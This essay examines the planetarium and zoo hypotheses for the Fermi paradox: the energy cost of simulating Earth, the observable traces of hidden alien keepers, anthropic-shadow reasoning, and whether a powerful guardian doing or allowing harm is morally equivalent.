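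The check supports both conclusions in his article. Simulating the Earth would take far less energy than a galaxy contains. Simulating a region 100 light years across would take more than the whole visible universe contains, but by a small enough factor that a slightly colder computer could do it with the energy available.

Webb draws a stronger conclusion from the 100 AU limit. When he wrote, Voyager 1 had reached 127 AU without hitting "a metal wall painted black", so he infers that we don't live in a perfect simulation. That follows if Baxter's limit is right and the keeper has only one galaxy's resources. Webb acknowledges that this doesn't exclude a slightly imperfect simulation. Nobody was aboard Voyager, so a keeper could intercept the probe at the wall and fake the small amount of radio data it sends back.

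### The same bill, judged twice

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, used the same two limits as Baxter and got the same energy requirement for simulating the Earth. He called a full simulation of our planet "practically impossible", while Baxter thought it within reach. Their conclusions differed mainly because they disagreed about how often the keeper has to spend that energy.

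Vazza argues that a simulation must dissipate roughly 2.5 × 10⁵² joules at every time step. The Milky Way's mass-energy could power about nine million steps. If each step lasted one second, that energy would run the simulation for 106 days of simulated time. It would last less than 10⁻³⁶ simulated seconds if each step were the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, which is the natural step for a simulation at the finest scale in known physics.

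But Landauer's limit sets a minimum energy only for erasing information. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle work reversibly, keeping enough information at each step to run backwards. Vazza grants this in a footnote and replies that some logical operations and error correction still erase bits. They do, but that doesn't mean the computer must erase its entire memory at every step. A nearly reversible computer would use far less energy than Vazza calculates, though nobody has shown how to build one on anything like this scale.

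The result also depends on how a galactic civilisation is defined. A civilisation of Kardashev's original Type III, with a power of 4 × 10³⁷ watts, would have to accumulate energy for 20 million years to erase the Earth's bits once.

Temperature could change the energy required even more. Sandberg, Armstrong and Cirkovic propose that old civilisations are dormant until the universe gets colder, and calculate that waiting could multiply the computation they can achieve by 10³⁰. If the energy needed to erase a bit fell by that factor, simulating the Earth would take about 40 years of humanity's present energy use. A keeper could wait if the people existed only in the simulation, because they would never notice that it started late, but living people behind a screen need a sky now.

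Finally, Bekenstein's formula gives the most information that the Earth could hold, not the amount it does hold. The planet has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, and the disorder of ordinary warm rock is something like ten bits per atom. By that rough estimate, describing the Earth's actual state would take about 10⁵¹ bits, a factor of 10²⁴ below the limit. Baxter and Vazza both calculated what a keeper would need to be certain of passing every conceivable test, which is much more than it needs to fool us.

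### A cheaper Earth

Vazza also estimated the energy needed to simulate the whole visible universe and a low-resolution Earth. Simulating the universe would require encoding 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits, which would take more than 10³⁰ times the energy the universe contains. So a universe like ours can't hold a perfect simulation of itself.

For the less detailed simulation of Earth, Vazza looked for the coarsest resolution that would still agree with experiments. Physicists have detected neutrinos with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which can pass through the planet. Their wavelength is about 10⁻²³ metres, so Vazza requires the simulation to resolve the Earth's interior to that scale. He estimates that this requires 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. Encoding them once takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

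Running this simulation is the hard part. To follow the neutrinos, it has to advance in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Vazza considers a black hole, which seems to be the fastest computer that physics allows, and finds that it would need between 4.2 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds (1.3 million to 95 million years) to simulate one second. Vazza's preprint gives the lower figure as 14 million years, a slip in converting the seconds. Even at the faster speed, simulating a century would take about 300,000 times the present age of the universe.

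He then relaxes the time step to 10⁻²⁰ seconds, close to the shortest interval anyone has measured directly, so a simulated second takes at most about 10,000 seconds to compute. He objects that this is still much slower than real time, but people inside a simulation couldn't tell. A century for them would take about a million years outside, and a keeper as old as the ones Ball imagined could wait that long. The obstacle would be energy, because erasing every bit at every step for a century would use about 6% of the Milky Way's mass-energy at 2.7 K, and vastly more than all of it at the temperatures at which Vazza's black holes compute.

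The memory estimate is less secure than these figures suggest. Vazza scaled down the Earth's 10⁷⁵ bits by comparing the areas of two patches, one a Planck length wide and the other a neutrino wavelength wide. Bekenstein's formula contains no smallest length, so it gives no clear reason to scale the answer this way.

The more important gap is that a keeper only has to make the right flash appear in the detector, without following a neutrino through the mantle. Vazza himself remarks that the simulator would need just "a modest amount of extra computing resources" to produce fake data for astronomers. On his own account, then, nearly all of the computation goes into simulating the ground in detail that nobody sees.

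### Simulating minds and what they notice

Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, considered this less demanding method. He argued that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, posthuman civilisations almost never simulate their own history, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. His simulators are curious descendants, but a keeper could use the same method to hide a crowded Galaxy.

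Bostrom based his estimate on simulating brains rather than physical matter. The human senses deliver at most about 10⁸ bits per second, and he treats the computation needed to simulate this input as negligible compared with that needed to simulate the cortex.

Nobody knows how many operations per second it takes to reproduce one brain, but suppose it is 10¹⁷. Eight billion brains would then need 8 × 10²⁶ operations per second, and their senses about a billionth as many. If each operation erased one bit at 2.7 K, running all of humanity's minds would take at least about 20 kilowatts. Real computers use far more than this minimum, but Vazza's lowest-energy Earth would have used up stars.

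This estimate leaves out the world around the brains. According to the May 2001 draft of *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, the simulator might have to represent our computers continuously, down to individual logic elements, because we would notice if they gave wrong answers. For most other things, it could track what everybody believes and fill in microscopic detail when someone is about to look.

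Whether this works depends on how much unseen detail affects what people see. A virus that nobody has examined can still cause an outbreak across a city. A keeper could decide who falls ill without simulating the virus, but doctors will later compare the cases, sequence the virus and reconstruct how it spread. The keeper would then have to make the evidence look as though every infection had happened.

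### Objections to the estimates

These energy requirements all depend on the laws of physics as we know them. Webb notes that if the keepers could change Boltzmann's constant, the argument could go no further. Vazza explored this possibility by simulating a million imaginary universes in which six constants, including the speed of light and the strength of gravity, each varied over 40 orders of magnitude. The inhabitants of some of these universes could run the low-resolution Earth in real time on a reasonable amount of power, but only where the constants differed enormously from ours. He could say nothing about simulators with entirely different laws. He compares us to creatures in the video game *Pac-Man*, who would measure energy in "Power Pellets" and never suspect that gravity exists.

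This objection protects the simulation hypothesis, but it makes the planetarium less useful as an answer to the Fermi paradox. If the keepers live in another universe with different laws, the Galaxy's great age may be part of the illusion, and the planetarium hypothesis undermines itself as Ball's laboratory hypothesis did. A keeper who lives in the real Milky Way and hides only its other inhabitants avoids this problem, but is bound by our physical laws. Bostrom also notes that even our own universe may contain undiscovered phenomena that would let computers exceed the present theoretical limits.

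*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that a simulated universe is logically impossible. It claims that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can derive, so a computer would always leave something out. Even if that is right, a planetarium only has to supply a finite number of people with a finite number of readings, each to a limited number of decimal places, and a computer can store any finite list.

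Universe Today's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox VII* collects several other replies. Milan Ćirković argued in 2008 that advanced civilisations would prefer compact, efficient homes to galactic empires. In that case there may be no Type III civilisation to build Baxter's perfect Earth, which would need 140,000 times what a star could supply. The astronomer David Kipping calculated that the chance that we are simulated is below 50% but approaches 50% as the possible number of simulations grows. That limit mostly reflects his starting assumption of even odds that anyone ever runs such simulations.

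Webb's main objection is Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. When we throw a ball, we can suppose that it obeys the law of gravity, or that a machine contains the law and displays a ball obeying it. The second explanation needs everything in the first, plus the machine. I find this a convincing reason not to believe in a planetarium, though it can't rule one out. According to Webb, Baxter offered the idea only as a possibility to eliminate.

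### The cost of consistency

Baxter's basic requirement was that experiments should always give consistent results, which becomes harder to achieve as people build more instruments. In 1604, a faked exploding star would have had to convince only naked-eye observers. Today it would also need to include a burst of neutrinos, which detectors on opposite sides of the Earth should register up to 0.04 seconds apart. The light would need to arrive later, and radio, visible-light and X-ray telescopes would all need to find the same expanding cloud in the same place.

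Scientists can compare *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of results from *n* instruments recording the same event. Ten instruments allow 45 comparisons, an eleventh adds ten more, and a hundred allow 4,950.

A keeper can pass all of these tests at once by running a single accurate model of the star and deriving every reading from it. If it tries to save effort by inventing each reading when somebody looks, it must remember everything it has shown anyone and make each new detail consistent with that record. Storing old observations is easy, but working out everything they jointly imply may take nearly as much computing as running the accurate model.

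A shortcut in the false sky also constrains what the keeper must show later. Astronomers recorded where the supernova of 1604 appeared and how it faded. If the keeper showed them only a point of light, it had to add a cloud of debris once astronomers had telescopes that could detect one, with a position, size and speed that fit the earlier records.

*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) lists possible signs of a simulation, including the limits of a finite grid and rounding errors in the laws of physics. Silas Beane and colleagues worked out the case in which space is a cubic grid. Vazza reports their finding that the energies of cosmic rays already limit the grid's spacing to roughly 10⁻²⁷ metres. Each tighter limit would force the keeper to refine the grid or find another trick.

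Suppose an astronomer finds a mistake in the simulation, such as two old photographs of the same star that can't both be right. In the May 2001 draft of his paper, Bostrom proposes that the simulation's director could edit the brains of anyone who had noticed. This is easy if the only person who knows is asleep, but if everyone who knows tells two more people each day, nearly 60,000 people will know after ten days. The director then has to change their memories, the photographs, the emails, the draft article and the copies on disconnected hard drives, and give these people another explanation for why they stayed up all night. It may be simpler to restore a saved copy of the world from before the discovery and run it again without the mistake.

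A keeper that has put a screen around real people can't restore them from a saved copy. To make them forget a discovery, it would have to alter their brains, which Starfleet's doctors tried with Liko and could not do for Vorin in "Homeward". Its best protection against discovery may be our habit of blaming our own equipment. Baxter joked that everybody could reproduce cold fusion for the first few weeks and then nobody could, because the keepers took that long to fix the bug. Scientists blamed experimental error, and the early reports are still in libraries. A keeper could leave an isolated anomaly alone because scientists would probably dismiss it as an error, but not one that every new detector confirmed.

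This may be why Baxter's limit applied to a *coherent* culture spanning 100 light years. Settlements that never shared observations could each be shown a different sky, but a connected culture would notice the differences. A keeper short of computing power would therefore want to keep us close to home. The notes on his talk mention this way of saving computing power, in which the keepers use taboos or control of the space programme to keep us away from places where the illusion is weak.

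## Traces a hidden guardian might leave

A guardian that leaves the real sky in place doesn't need the computing power to simulate a false one, as a planetarium would, but it has to hide everything it owns. Its home, guards and waste are all out among the stars, where our instruments could in principle find them.

### Waste heat and warning beacons

The science fiction writer James Cambias argues in a 2024 blog post, *The Zoo Hypothesis: Objections*, that zookeepers couldn't stay hidden. He assumes that the keepers want to protect young worlds from expanding civilisations, that nothing they build can travel faster than light, and that the zoo takes up less than half of their resources. The keepers would need ships or guard posts on every side of us, tens of light years away.

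Suppose the keepers live 1,000 light years from Earth and station guards all around it, 50 light years away. A guard bound for the far side needs at least 1,050 years to get there. Light that leaves the keepers' home on the same day reaches Earth after 1,000 years, so light from a civilisation with starships arrives before the guards can surround us. Cambias argues that such a civilisation inevitably gives off heat, radio waves and laser light, and that a more distant one would be brighter because it needs more energy to reach us.

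His timing is right, but the light may be too faint to detect. Cambias expects the keepers to rank at Type I or above on Kardashev's scale. Kardashev originally put a Type I civilisation's energy use at 4 × 10¹² watts. An Earth-like planet absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and gives off the same amount as heat, so a Type I civilisation would add about 0.003% to its planet's natural glow. No present telescope could detect that from 1,000 light years away. A Type II civilisation, which turns the output of a whole star into waste heat, would be much easier to find. The objection is therefore strong against keepers who use energy on the scale of a star, but weak against those who use far less.

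Light also passes us only once. If the keepers' home was 1,000 light-years away and stopped giving off heat a million years ago, the last of that heat passed the Earth about 999,000 years ago, but automated guards could still be operating.

Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024) replies to Cambias that keepers might set up a zoo only when the species inside becomes able to detect them, though it grants that the problem of detection remains. The delay would make hiding harder in one respect, because keepers can't hide light that has already left their home. The first satellite to survey the sky in infrared flew in 1983. To hide from it, keepers 1,000 light years away would have had to dim their home by about the year 983, centuries before anyone on Earth had a telescope.

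Cambias also thinks keepers would have to mark the zoo's borders. Shooting at approaching ships would be a clumsy warning, and the ships' owners might shoot back, so beacons would be safer. The keepers could aim our zoo's beacons outwards so that we never saw them. But he reasons that each zoo can hold only one planet with life, since a species from one planet might otherwise colonise the others. If there are many zoos, we should be able to see the beacons around the other zoos.

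Keepers could avoid this by sending narrow-beam warnings to ships they had spotted, or by giving every new starfaring civilisation a map. A lone keeper with nobody to warn would need no beacons.

### How small a watch could be

Cambias accepts that the guard posts may be automated, but he expects us to see the civilisation behind them. His objection therefore depends heavily on the zoo being a minor project of a large society. A machine that only watched us might have no such society behind it. A million one-kilowatt probes would use a billion watts, about the output of one large power station.

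Stopping intruders is harder than watching, but it needn't take much energy either. A one-gram pebble in the path of a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would hit it with the energy of about 100 tonnes of TNT. Most of the difficulty would be getting the pebble to the right place.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu expect an interstellar probe to be between one and ten metres across. In 2011 they estimated how much of each region of the solar system people had searched finely enough to find one. Starting from even odds that a region contained a probe, they put the chance that it contained none at 75% or more for the Earth's surface, at most 65% for the Moon and about 50% for Mars. People had searched less than a thousandth of the asteroid belt and the space beyond it, so the odds there had hardly changed. Sharper pictures alone may not be enough to identify a probe, because a ten-metre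 boulder and a ten-metre satellite look much the same from lunar orbit. They suggest also looking for unexpected heat or odd minerals.

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu set deliberate concealment aside as untestable, so these estimates cover only probes that nobody has tried to hide. But concealment is untestable only if the keeper can defeat every possible instrument. A keeper might disguise a probe as a rock and still fail to match the temperature of the rocks around it. A search can therefore test for any keeper whose probes it would detect, including one that tried to hide them.

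### Dust that drifts past a quarantine

Crawford proposes looking for fine debris from other civilisations, which keepers may be unable to hide. In the 1990s A. V. Arkhipov pointed out that any spacefaring society will produce debris through collisions, explosions, mining and the breakup of abandoned structures. Starlight pushes the finest specks into interstellar space, and some will drift into our solar system. Keepers may have no way to stop them, even if they can turn back a starship. The specks could come from the keepers or from any of the civilisations whose existence they are hiding.

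In *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026) work out what we could learn by searching the Moon for such specks. They consider grains about 0.3 micrometres in radius. The thin gas between the stars carries these grains, and tough ones can last between 100 million and a billion years, long enough to drift hundreds or thousands of light years. Grains that hit the Moon at more than about five kilometres per second mostly melt or vaporise. But the pressure of sunlight slows some of them, and they estimate that between 0.02% and 0.3% of arriving grains land gently enough to survive. The Moon has been collecting dust for about four billion years, with no weather or moving continents to destroy it.

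Suppose researchers examined every grain in a cubic metre of lunar soil and found nothing artificial. Pinault and colleagues calculate that this would rule out, with 95% confidence, an average release of more than about a tenth of the Earth's mass in artificial dust per star over ten billion years. They count only stars like the Sun or slightly heavier, because fainter stars can't push out grains of this size. Humanity sends roughly 100 kilograms a year out of the solar system, mainly as a few spacecraft. At that rate, releasing a tenth of the Earth's mass would take 6 × 10²¹ years.

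The limit is also an average across stars. If only one such star in a hundred ever had a civilisation that built on this scale, each of those civilisations would have to shed about ten Earth masses of dust before an empty sample could be evidence against them. If the dust stays within a few hundred light years of its source, and fewer than about one star in 10,000 ever produced any, the solar system may never have passed through it. Finding no dust would therefore be evidence against a Galaxy that once had many civilisations building on this scale, but almost no evidence against a lone keeper, which is the easiest version of the zoo hypothesis to believe.

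Even this limit holds only if every grain that lands gently stays recognisable and researchers spot it in the laboratory. The Apollo missions brought back roughly a quarter to a third of a cubic metre of soil, and nobody can yet examine a whole cubic metre grain by grain. If lunar miners one day screened the soil over a tenth of a square kilometre, the limit would become 100,000 times tighter.

If researchers found a speck of an unknown alloy and ruled out our own spacecraft as its source, it would show that somebody else had technology at some time in the past few billion years. This would make hidden keepers more plausible, but it would not show that anyone is hiding now, because the alloy's makers could have died out long before there were people on Earth.

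### Living planets without technology

Keepers would also find it hard to hide the planets that civilisations come from. Crawford notes that a planet like Earth could stay habitable for a billion years or more after complex life appears, long enough for perhaps dozens of technological species to arise one after another. If astronomers find that rich biospheres are common but see no technology on any of them, he thinks this might hint that somebody is hiding it.

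The strength of the hint depends on how long technology lasts. Suppose astronomers study 1,000 living planets, each of which produces 20 technological species over a billion years (the numbers are invented). If each species has visible technology for 10,000 years, astronomers should expect to see an average of 0.2 of them at any one time. There is an 82% chance that they will see none, so the absence would not be suspicious. If the technology stays visible for a million years, they should expect to see 20, and seeing none would need an explanation.

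Hidden keepers would be one explanation. Another is that complex life very rarely leads to technology, a possibility that writers on the Fermi paradox call a great filter. Crawford accepts that the observation would leave us choosing between these two, and suggests that we might have to send probes to the planets to find out. Earth's history fits the great filter quite well, since animals lived on land for hundreds of millions of years before one species built a radio.

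The opposite result, that living planets are very rare, would weaken the zoo hypothesis more, because guardians would have few places to come from and little to protect.

### Sightings and signals we might misread

Crawford doesn't count reports of strange craft as evidence of a hidden guardian, though they look like the most direct trace. He finds no persuasive case that unidentified anomalous phenomena are extraterrestrial, and no logical connection between the two. He also argues that if visitors were operating on Earth today, the Galaxy would have to be full of technological beings, but nothing else suggests that it is.

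This last reason is the weakest of Crawford's three. In Hanson's model the visitors come from a star that formed alongside the Sun, and the rest of the Galaxy can be empty. Crawford's other two reasons also apply to Hanson's visitors. Crawford still wants scientists to study the reports, because unexplained observations may teach us something new.

Astronomers could also mistake an artificial signal for a natural one. Crawford quotes Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which astronomers treat every observation as natural unless it is clearly artificial. The more theories they have, the harder it is to show that a signal is deliberate. A keeper could exploit that habit, but Crawford doubts that it explains the silence, since some civilisations would presumably want us to notice them.

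### Asking the watchers to answer

Unlike a search for dust or probes, the invitation that de Magalhães proposes requires a keeper's cooperation. He wants to broadcast it on ordinary radio and television because he reasons that anyone watching the Earth must already be monitoring our broadcasts. The late Allen Tough had earlier put up a website inviting extraterrestrials to get in touch, but they would have needed internet access to reply.

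The plan is for many stations to broadcast the same message repeatedly, preferably at the high frequencies that television uses, because the upper atmosphere traps most AM radio. In the message, we would mention the zoo hypothesis, say that we would like to talk, ask for help because we now have the means to destroy ourselves, and invite the watchers to reply on the same channels. De Magalhães argues that this would add little danger, because it would only reach listeners who can already hear us.

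He gives three possible reasons for getting no answer: nobody is listening, the watchers missed the message, or they received it and ignored it. We couldn't tell these apart. Suppose someone gives the zoo hypothesis a 10% chance and thinks a keeper would have a 5% chance of answering. After hearing nothing, she should lower the 10% to about 9.5%. If ten invitations went unanswered, and each had the same independent chance of an answer, the figure would be about 6%. But the chances are probably not independent, because a keeper with a good reason to ignore the first invitation is likely to ignore the next nine. Silence is no evidence against the keepers Ball described, because he predicted they would never let us find them.

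De Magalhães points out that if we asked for help, keepers who heard the request and stayed silent would have decided to refuse us, and they would have to justify that decision if we ever met them.

### Good luck as a trace

A keeper that guides us covertly could leave a trace even without visible machines or stray heat, because its successes would add up to a run of unlikely good fortune.

Suppose humanity has been through ten crises, and each had an 80% chance of ending safely without help (the numbers are invented). The chance that all ten would end safely without help is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, compared with 100% if there is a perfectly effective guardian. So ten safe endings are about nine times as likely with such a guardian as without one.

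We have to multiply our starting odds by nine, which doesn't make the guardian 90% likely. Those odds should be very low, because the guardian has to exist, know about us, care what happens to us, be able to control our crises and leave no other sign. If we start at one in a million, ten safe endings raise the probability to about one in 107,000, and it would take 62 in a row to make the guardian as likely as not. If we start at 1%, ten safe endings raise it to about 9%.

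The nine-to-one ratio also depends on the 80% chance of a safe ending, which nobody can measure directly. Historians can list what might have gone wrong in a crisis, but they can't rerun it. The crises may have been safer than they looked. If we think it equally likely that the true chance was 80% in every crisis or 98% in every crisis, the probability of ten safe endings without a guardian is the average of 11% and 82%, or about 46%. The ratio favoring a guardian then falls to about two to one. If there was no guardian, ten safe endings should also make us 88% confident that the true chance was 98%. A surprising run of safe endings is usually better evidence that we misjudged the risks than that somebody was helping.

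### Crises that would have left no one to count them

The inference may be even weaker if the crisis would have killed everyone had it ended badly. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from history will tend to underestimate it if the catastrophe could have prevented them from existing. They call the part of the past that people cannot observe for this reason the anthropic shadow.

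In their simplest model, a catastrophe happens with probability *P*, and humanity survives it with probability *Q*. Given that people exist to look back, the probability that they find the catastrophe in their past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*).

If a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, people alive at the end of that period will find one in their past only 9% of the time. Anyone who took 9% as the real risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. As the chance of survival approaches zero, the error grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give us no confidence about events that would certainly have wiped us out. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) make the same point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, observing that people can only ever find that their own species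 has survived so far.

The same reasoning applies to the ten crises. If any one failure would have killed everyone, then anyone alive to look back will see ten safe endings, with or without a guardian. The table shows what happens in between, assuming somebody is alive to look back. This new calculation still gives each crisis an 80% chance of ending safely without a guardian.

| Chance that a failed crisis leaves people to look back | How strongly ten safe endings favour a perfect guardian |
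|---|---|
| 100% | 9.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 7.6 to 1 |
| 50% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.3 to 1 |
| 0% | 1 to 1 |

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects this way of reasoning. He imagines Jack, the latest in a long line of Earthlings who live with the risk of deadly eruptions, and Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth's history from safety. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so the anthropic shadow can't affect her. When she learns that life there has lasted a very long time, she can take this as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same conclusion, because he should reason from the evidence he has, even if he could not have had any other.

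Thomas accepts that survivors' historical records make the danger look smaller than it is. But their survival is itself evidence that the danger is small, and he calculates that the two effects cancel out. If he is right, Jack can also count his own survival as evidence for a guardian, and the ratio stays at nine to one even for crises that would have killed everyone.

The disagreement is about whether we may treat our existence as evidence or have to take it for granted. Thomas's comparison is persuasive, because it would be odd if Jack and Jill shared everything they knew about the Earth's past and still had to disagree about whether anyone was protecting it. But the answer makes little difference to the case for a guardian, because the dispute is over a factor between one and nine, far too small to overcome a starting probability of one in a million. The dispute also hardly matters for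 crises that would probably leave some survivors, as even a large nuclear war might.

A guardian that shields the Earth from asteroids raises the same problem in a form geologists could check. If it has been working long enough, the Earth should have fewer large craters than we would expect from the Moon's record, after allowing for erosion. The anthropic shadow also predicts a shortage, because an impact large enough to prevent humans from evolving can't be in our recent past. At present nobody can make the comparison well. Ćirković and colleagues note that precise dates for a large set of lunar craters are out of reach, and that most of the big craters come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

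Smaller impacts are more useful for telling a guardian apart from the anthropic shadow, because the shadow hides only impacts that would have left nobody to notice them. A guardian that cared about individual lives would want to stop smaller impacts too. In 1908 an object from space exploded over Siberia and flattened about 2,000 square kilometres of forest, so if a guardian was protecting the Earth then, it did not stop that object.

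## Doing and allowing when the bystander is far more powerful

If a guardian was watching the Earth in 1908, it let the object over Siberia fall. Most people would judge it much more harshly if it had thrown the object. That judgement reflects the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

Suppose a new virus will kill ten million people. In one version, a guardian makes the virus and releases it in a city. In the other, the virus passes from a bat to a farmer. The guardian could destroy the virus before the farmer infects anyone, but lets it spread. The same people die in both versions, and the guardian knows they will.

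### Why releasing the plague seems worse

In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), the philosopher Philippa Foot traced the difference between doing and allowing harm to two kinds of duty. We have a negative duty not to injure people and a positive duty to help them, and the negative duty is usually stricter. Foot thought there was something wrong with us for letting people starve in distant countries, but that it would be nonsense to treat this as no different from sending them poisoned food.

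Foot's distinction between doing and allowing harm limits what a guardian may do even when it wants to help. Suppose it can stop a natural plague only by releasing a milder virus, which makes people immune but kills ten thousand of them. By Foot's reasoning, it may not release the virus, even if doing so would save more lives overall. She imagined a judge who can save five hostages from rioters only by having an innocent man executed. She held that he may not, because he would be injuring one person in order to help others. By contrast, the driver of a runaway tram who must hit either five men or one should steer towards the one, because he will injure somebody whatever he does. The guardian is in the judge's position because it can avoid injuring anyone by not releasing the virus.

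Shelly Kagan attacked the doctrine in 1989 by questioning how doing harm differs from allowing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, one test he rejected asks whether the harm would have happened if the agent had never existed. This works for the two plagues, since the bat would have infected the farmer even without the guardian. But suppose a prince squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The king refuses, and the prince starves. Without the king, the prince would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed him, although he only refused to help. If we ask instead whether the harm would have happened had the agent acted differently, the distinction disappears, because the guardian could have prevented the natural plague too. Kagan and other critics concluded that no definition could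 both fit our judgements and pick out something that matters morally.

Warren Quinn, writing in the same year, offered a reason why the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters. He argued that if others could rightly kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than he would lose, his body would belong to the community and not to him. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that this doesn't explain why rights against harm should come first, since we could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

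In *If This Is My Body*, Fiona Woollard (2013) tried to supply both the definition and the missing reason. On her account, an agent does harm if some fact about its behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows harm if every relevant fact about its behaviour is a background condition. When the guardian releases the virus, the sequence starts with the guardian. In the natural plague, the sequence runs from the bat to the farmer to the city, and the guardian's failure to act is a background condition, like the absence of a wall in front of a rolling boulder.

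Her reason comes from what it takes for a body to belong to someone. Bob will die of a snake bite unless he reaches a hospital. He may drive past Victor, who is trapped in the path of a boulder, even though he could stop the boulder with his car. But he may not clear his own route by pushing a boulder onto Victor. The doctrine protects both men, because Victor's body wouldn't really be his own if Bob were allowed to kill him to save himself, and Bob's body wouldn't really be his own if he were required to die to save Victor. In the 3:16 AM interview *On Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard says that without such distinctions morality would be either much more demanding or much more permissive than we think it is.

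### When help costs almost nothing

Bob may drive past Victor because stopping would cost Bob his life. The guardian could save the farmer without noticing the expense.

Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A weaker version, which he thought was enough for his argument, applies when we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even if you muddy your clothes. Singer added that it makes no difference how far away the child is, or how many other people could help. On this view, a keeper 1,000 light years away whose machines are already here can't excuse its inaction by citing distance, or by saying that someone else in a crowded Galaxy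 might have acted.

One could reply that our only duty is to do no harm. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* argues that this would make it acceptable to watch a child drown.

The more serious objection is that Singer's principle is too demanding. He accepted that, given the state of the world, it would require us to be "working full time" to relieve great suffering. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Doing and Allowing Harm*, Woollard replies that we should look for the greatest duty to help that still leaves our bodies and possessions our own. On this view, we can have a duty to make some sacrifice to save the child in front of us, because such emergencies are rare, but not to make the same sacrifice for every distant stranger in need, because the demands would never stop.

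This defence depends on how much of the helper's life helping would take. About 60 million people die each year, or nearly two a second. A human rescuer who needed ten minutes for each could save at most 144 a day, even without sleeping. Suppose a machine guardian needed its full capacity for only a millionth of a second per person (an invented figure). Helping everyone would take it one minute a year, which would leave the rest of its time free and wouldn't threaten its ownership of anything.

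The objection could return for a keeper that looks after more worlds. With a million worlds like ours, the same machine would need 60 million seconds a year, almost twice as many as a year contains. It could then refuse to spend its whole existence on rescues, but it would still be obliged to save some people.

A machine may also have a weaker claim than a person to be excused from helping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm points out that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as people can, but that reasons based on the agent's own point of view may not apply to a machine with no experiences. Such a machine would still have to refrain from releasing a plague, but it might not be entitled to ignore one for its own sake.

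Jonathan Bennett would say that if helping is as easy as not harming, letting the plague run is as bad as releasing it, other things being equal. He thought killing usually seems worse than letting die because it is usually easier to avoid, and that difference disappears for a guardian that can avoid both with no effort. Quinn thought letting somebody die needs less justification than killing, but that an unjustified letting die can be as bad as an unjustified killing. In his comparison, the police need less justification than ordinary citizens to enter your home, but an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a burglar's.

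Quinn's view makes it hard for the guardian to justify standing by, because it can't give the reason people most often have, that helping would be too great a burden on them. Singer's principle allows a different justification, that a rescue might sacrifice something of ours that is comparably important, such as our independence. But this defence depends on a claim about what is good for the people at risk, and they may disagree.

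### A cordon is more than standing by

Now suppose another civilisation notices the plague and sends a ship with a cure, and the keeper turns the ship back. The keeper didn't create the virus, but it has removed something that would have stopped the plague.

Philosophers disagree about such cases. In Jeff McMahan's example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a firefighter's net and an enemy pulls the net away, which looks like killing. But if you stop your accountant from mistakenly giving a tenth of your income to a starving village, you seem merely to withhold aid, although people die because of something you did.

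Woollard (2019) explains that Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland want to add enabling harm as a third category alongside doing and allowing harm. Others put barrier cases on one side of the line between doing and allowing, or divide them according to who provided the barrier. These views have different consequences for a keeper that blocks somebody else's cure and for one that withdraws its own shield.

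| Philosopher | Turning back another civilisation's cure | Withdrawing the keeper's own shield |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn, Bennett | Doing harm | Doing harm |
| Samuel Rickless | Allowing harm | Allowing harm |
| McMahan | Doing harm, because the keeper didn't provide the cure | Allowing harm if the shield needs the keeper's upkeep |
| Woollard | Doing harm, because the senders meant the cure for us | Allowing harm, because the shield is the keeper's |
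| Matthew Hanser | Preventing a rescue, and worse than allowing harm because the cure isn't the keeper's | Preventing a rescue, but no worse than allowing harm |
| Barry and Øverland | Enabling harm, which is harder to justify than allowing it | Enabling harm |

Only Rickless would treat turning back the cure as no different in kind from leaving the farmer alone. Bennett doesn't think doing harm is in itself worse than allowing it, but the rest would ask the keeper for a better justification than a bystander needs. The keeper might have one, because a cordon also keeps out conquerors, and from a distance it may not be able to tell which kind of ship is coming. But once it knows a ship carries a cure, the need to keep visitors away wouldn't explain turning back the medicine too, because the keeper could take the cure and deliver it secretly.

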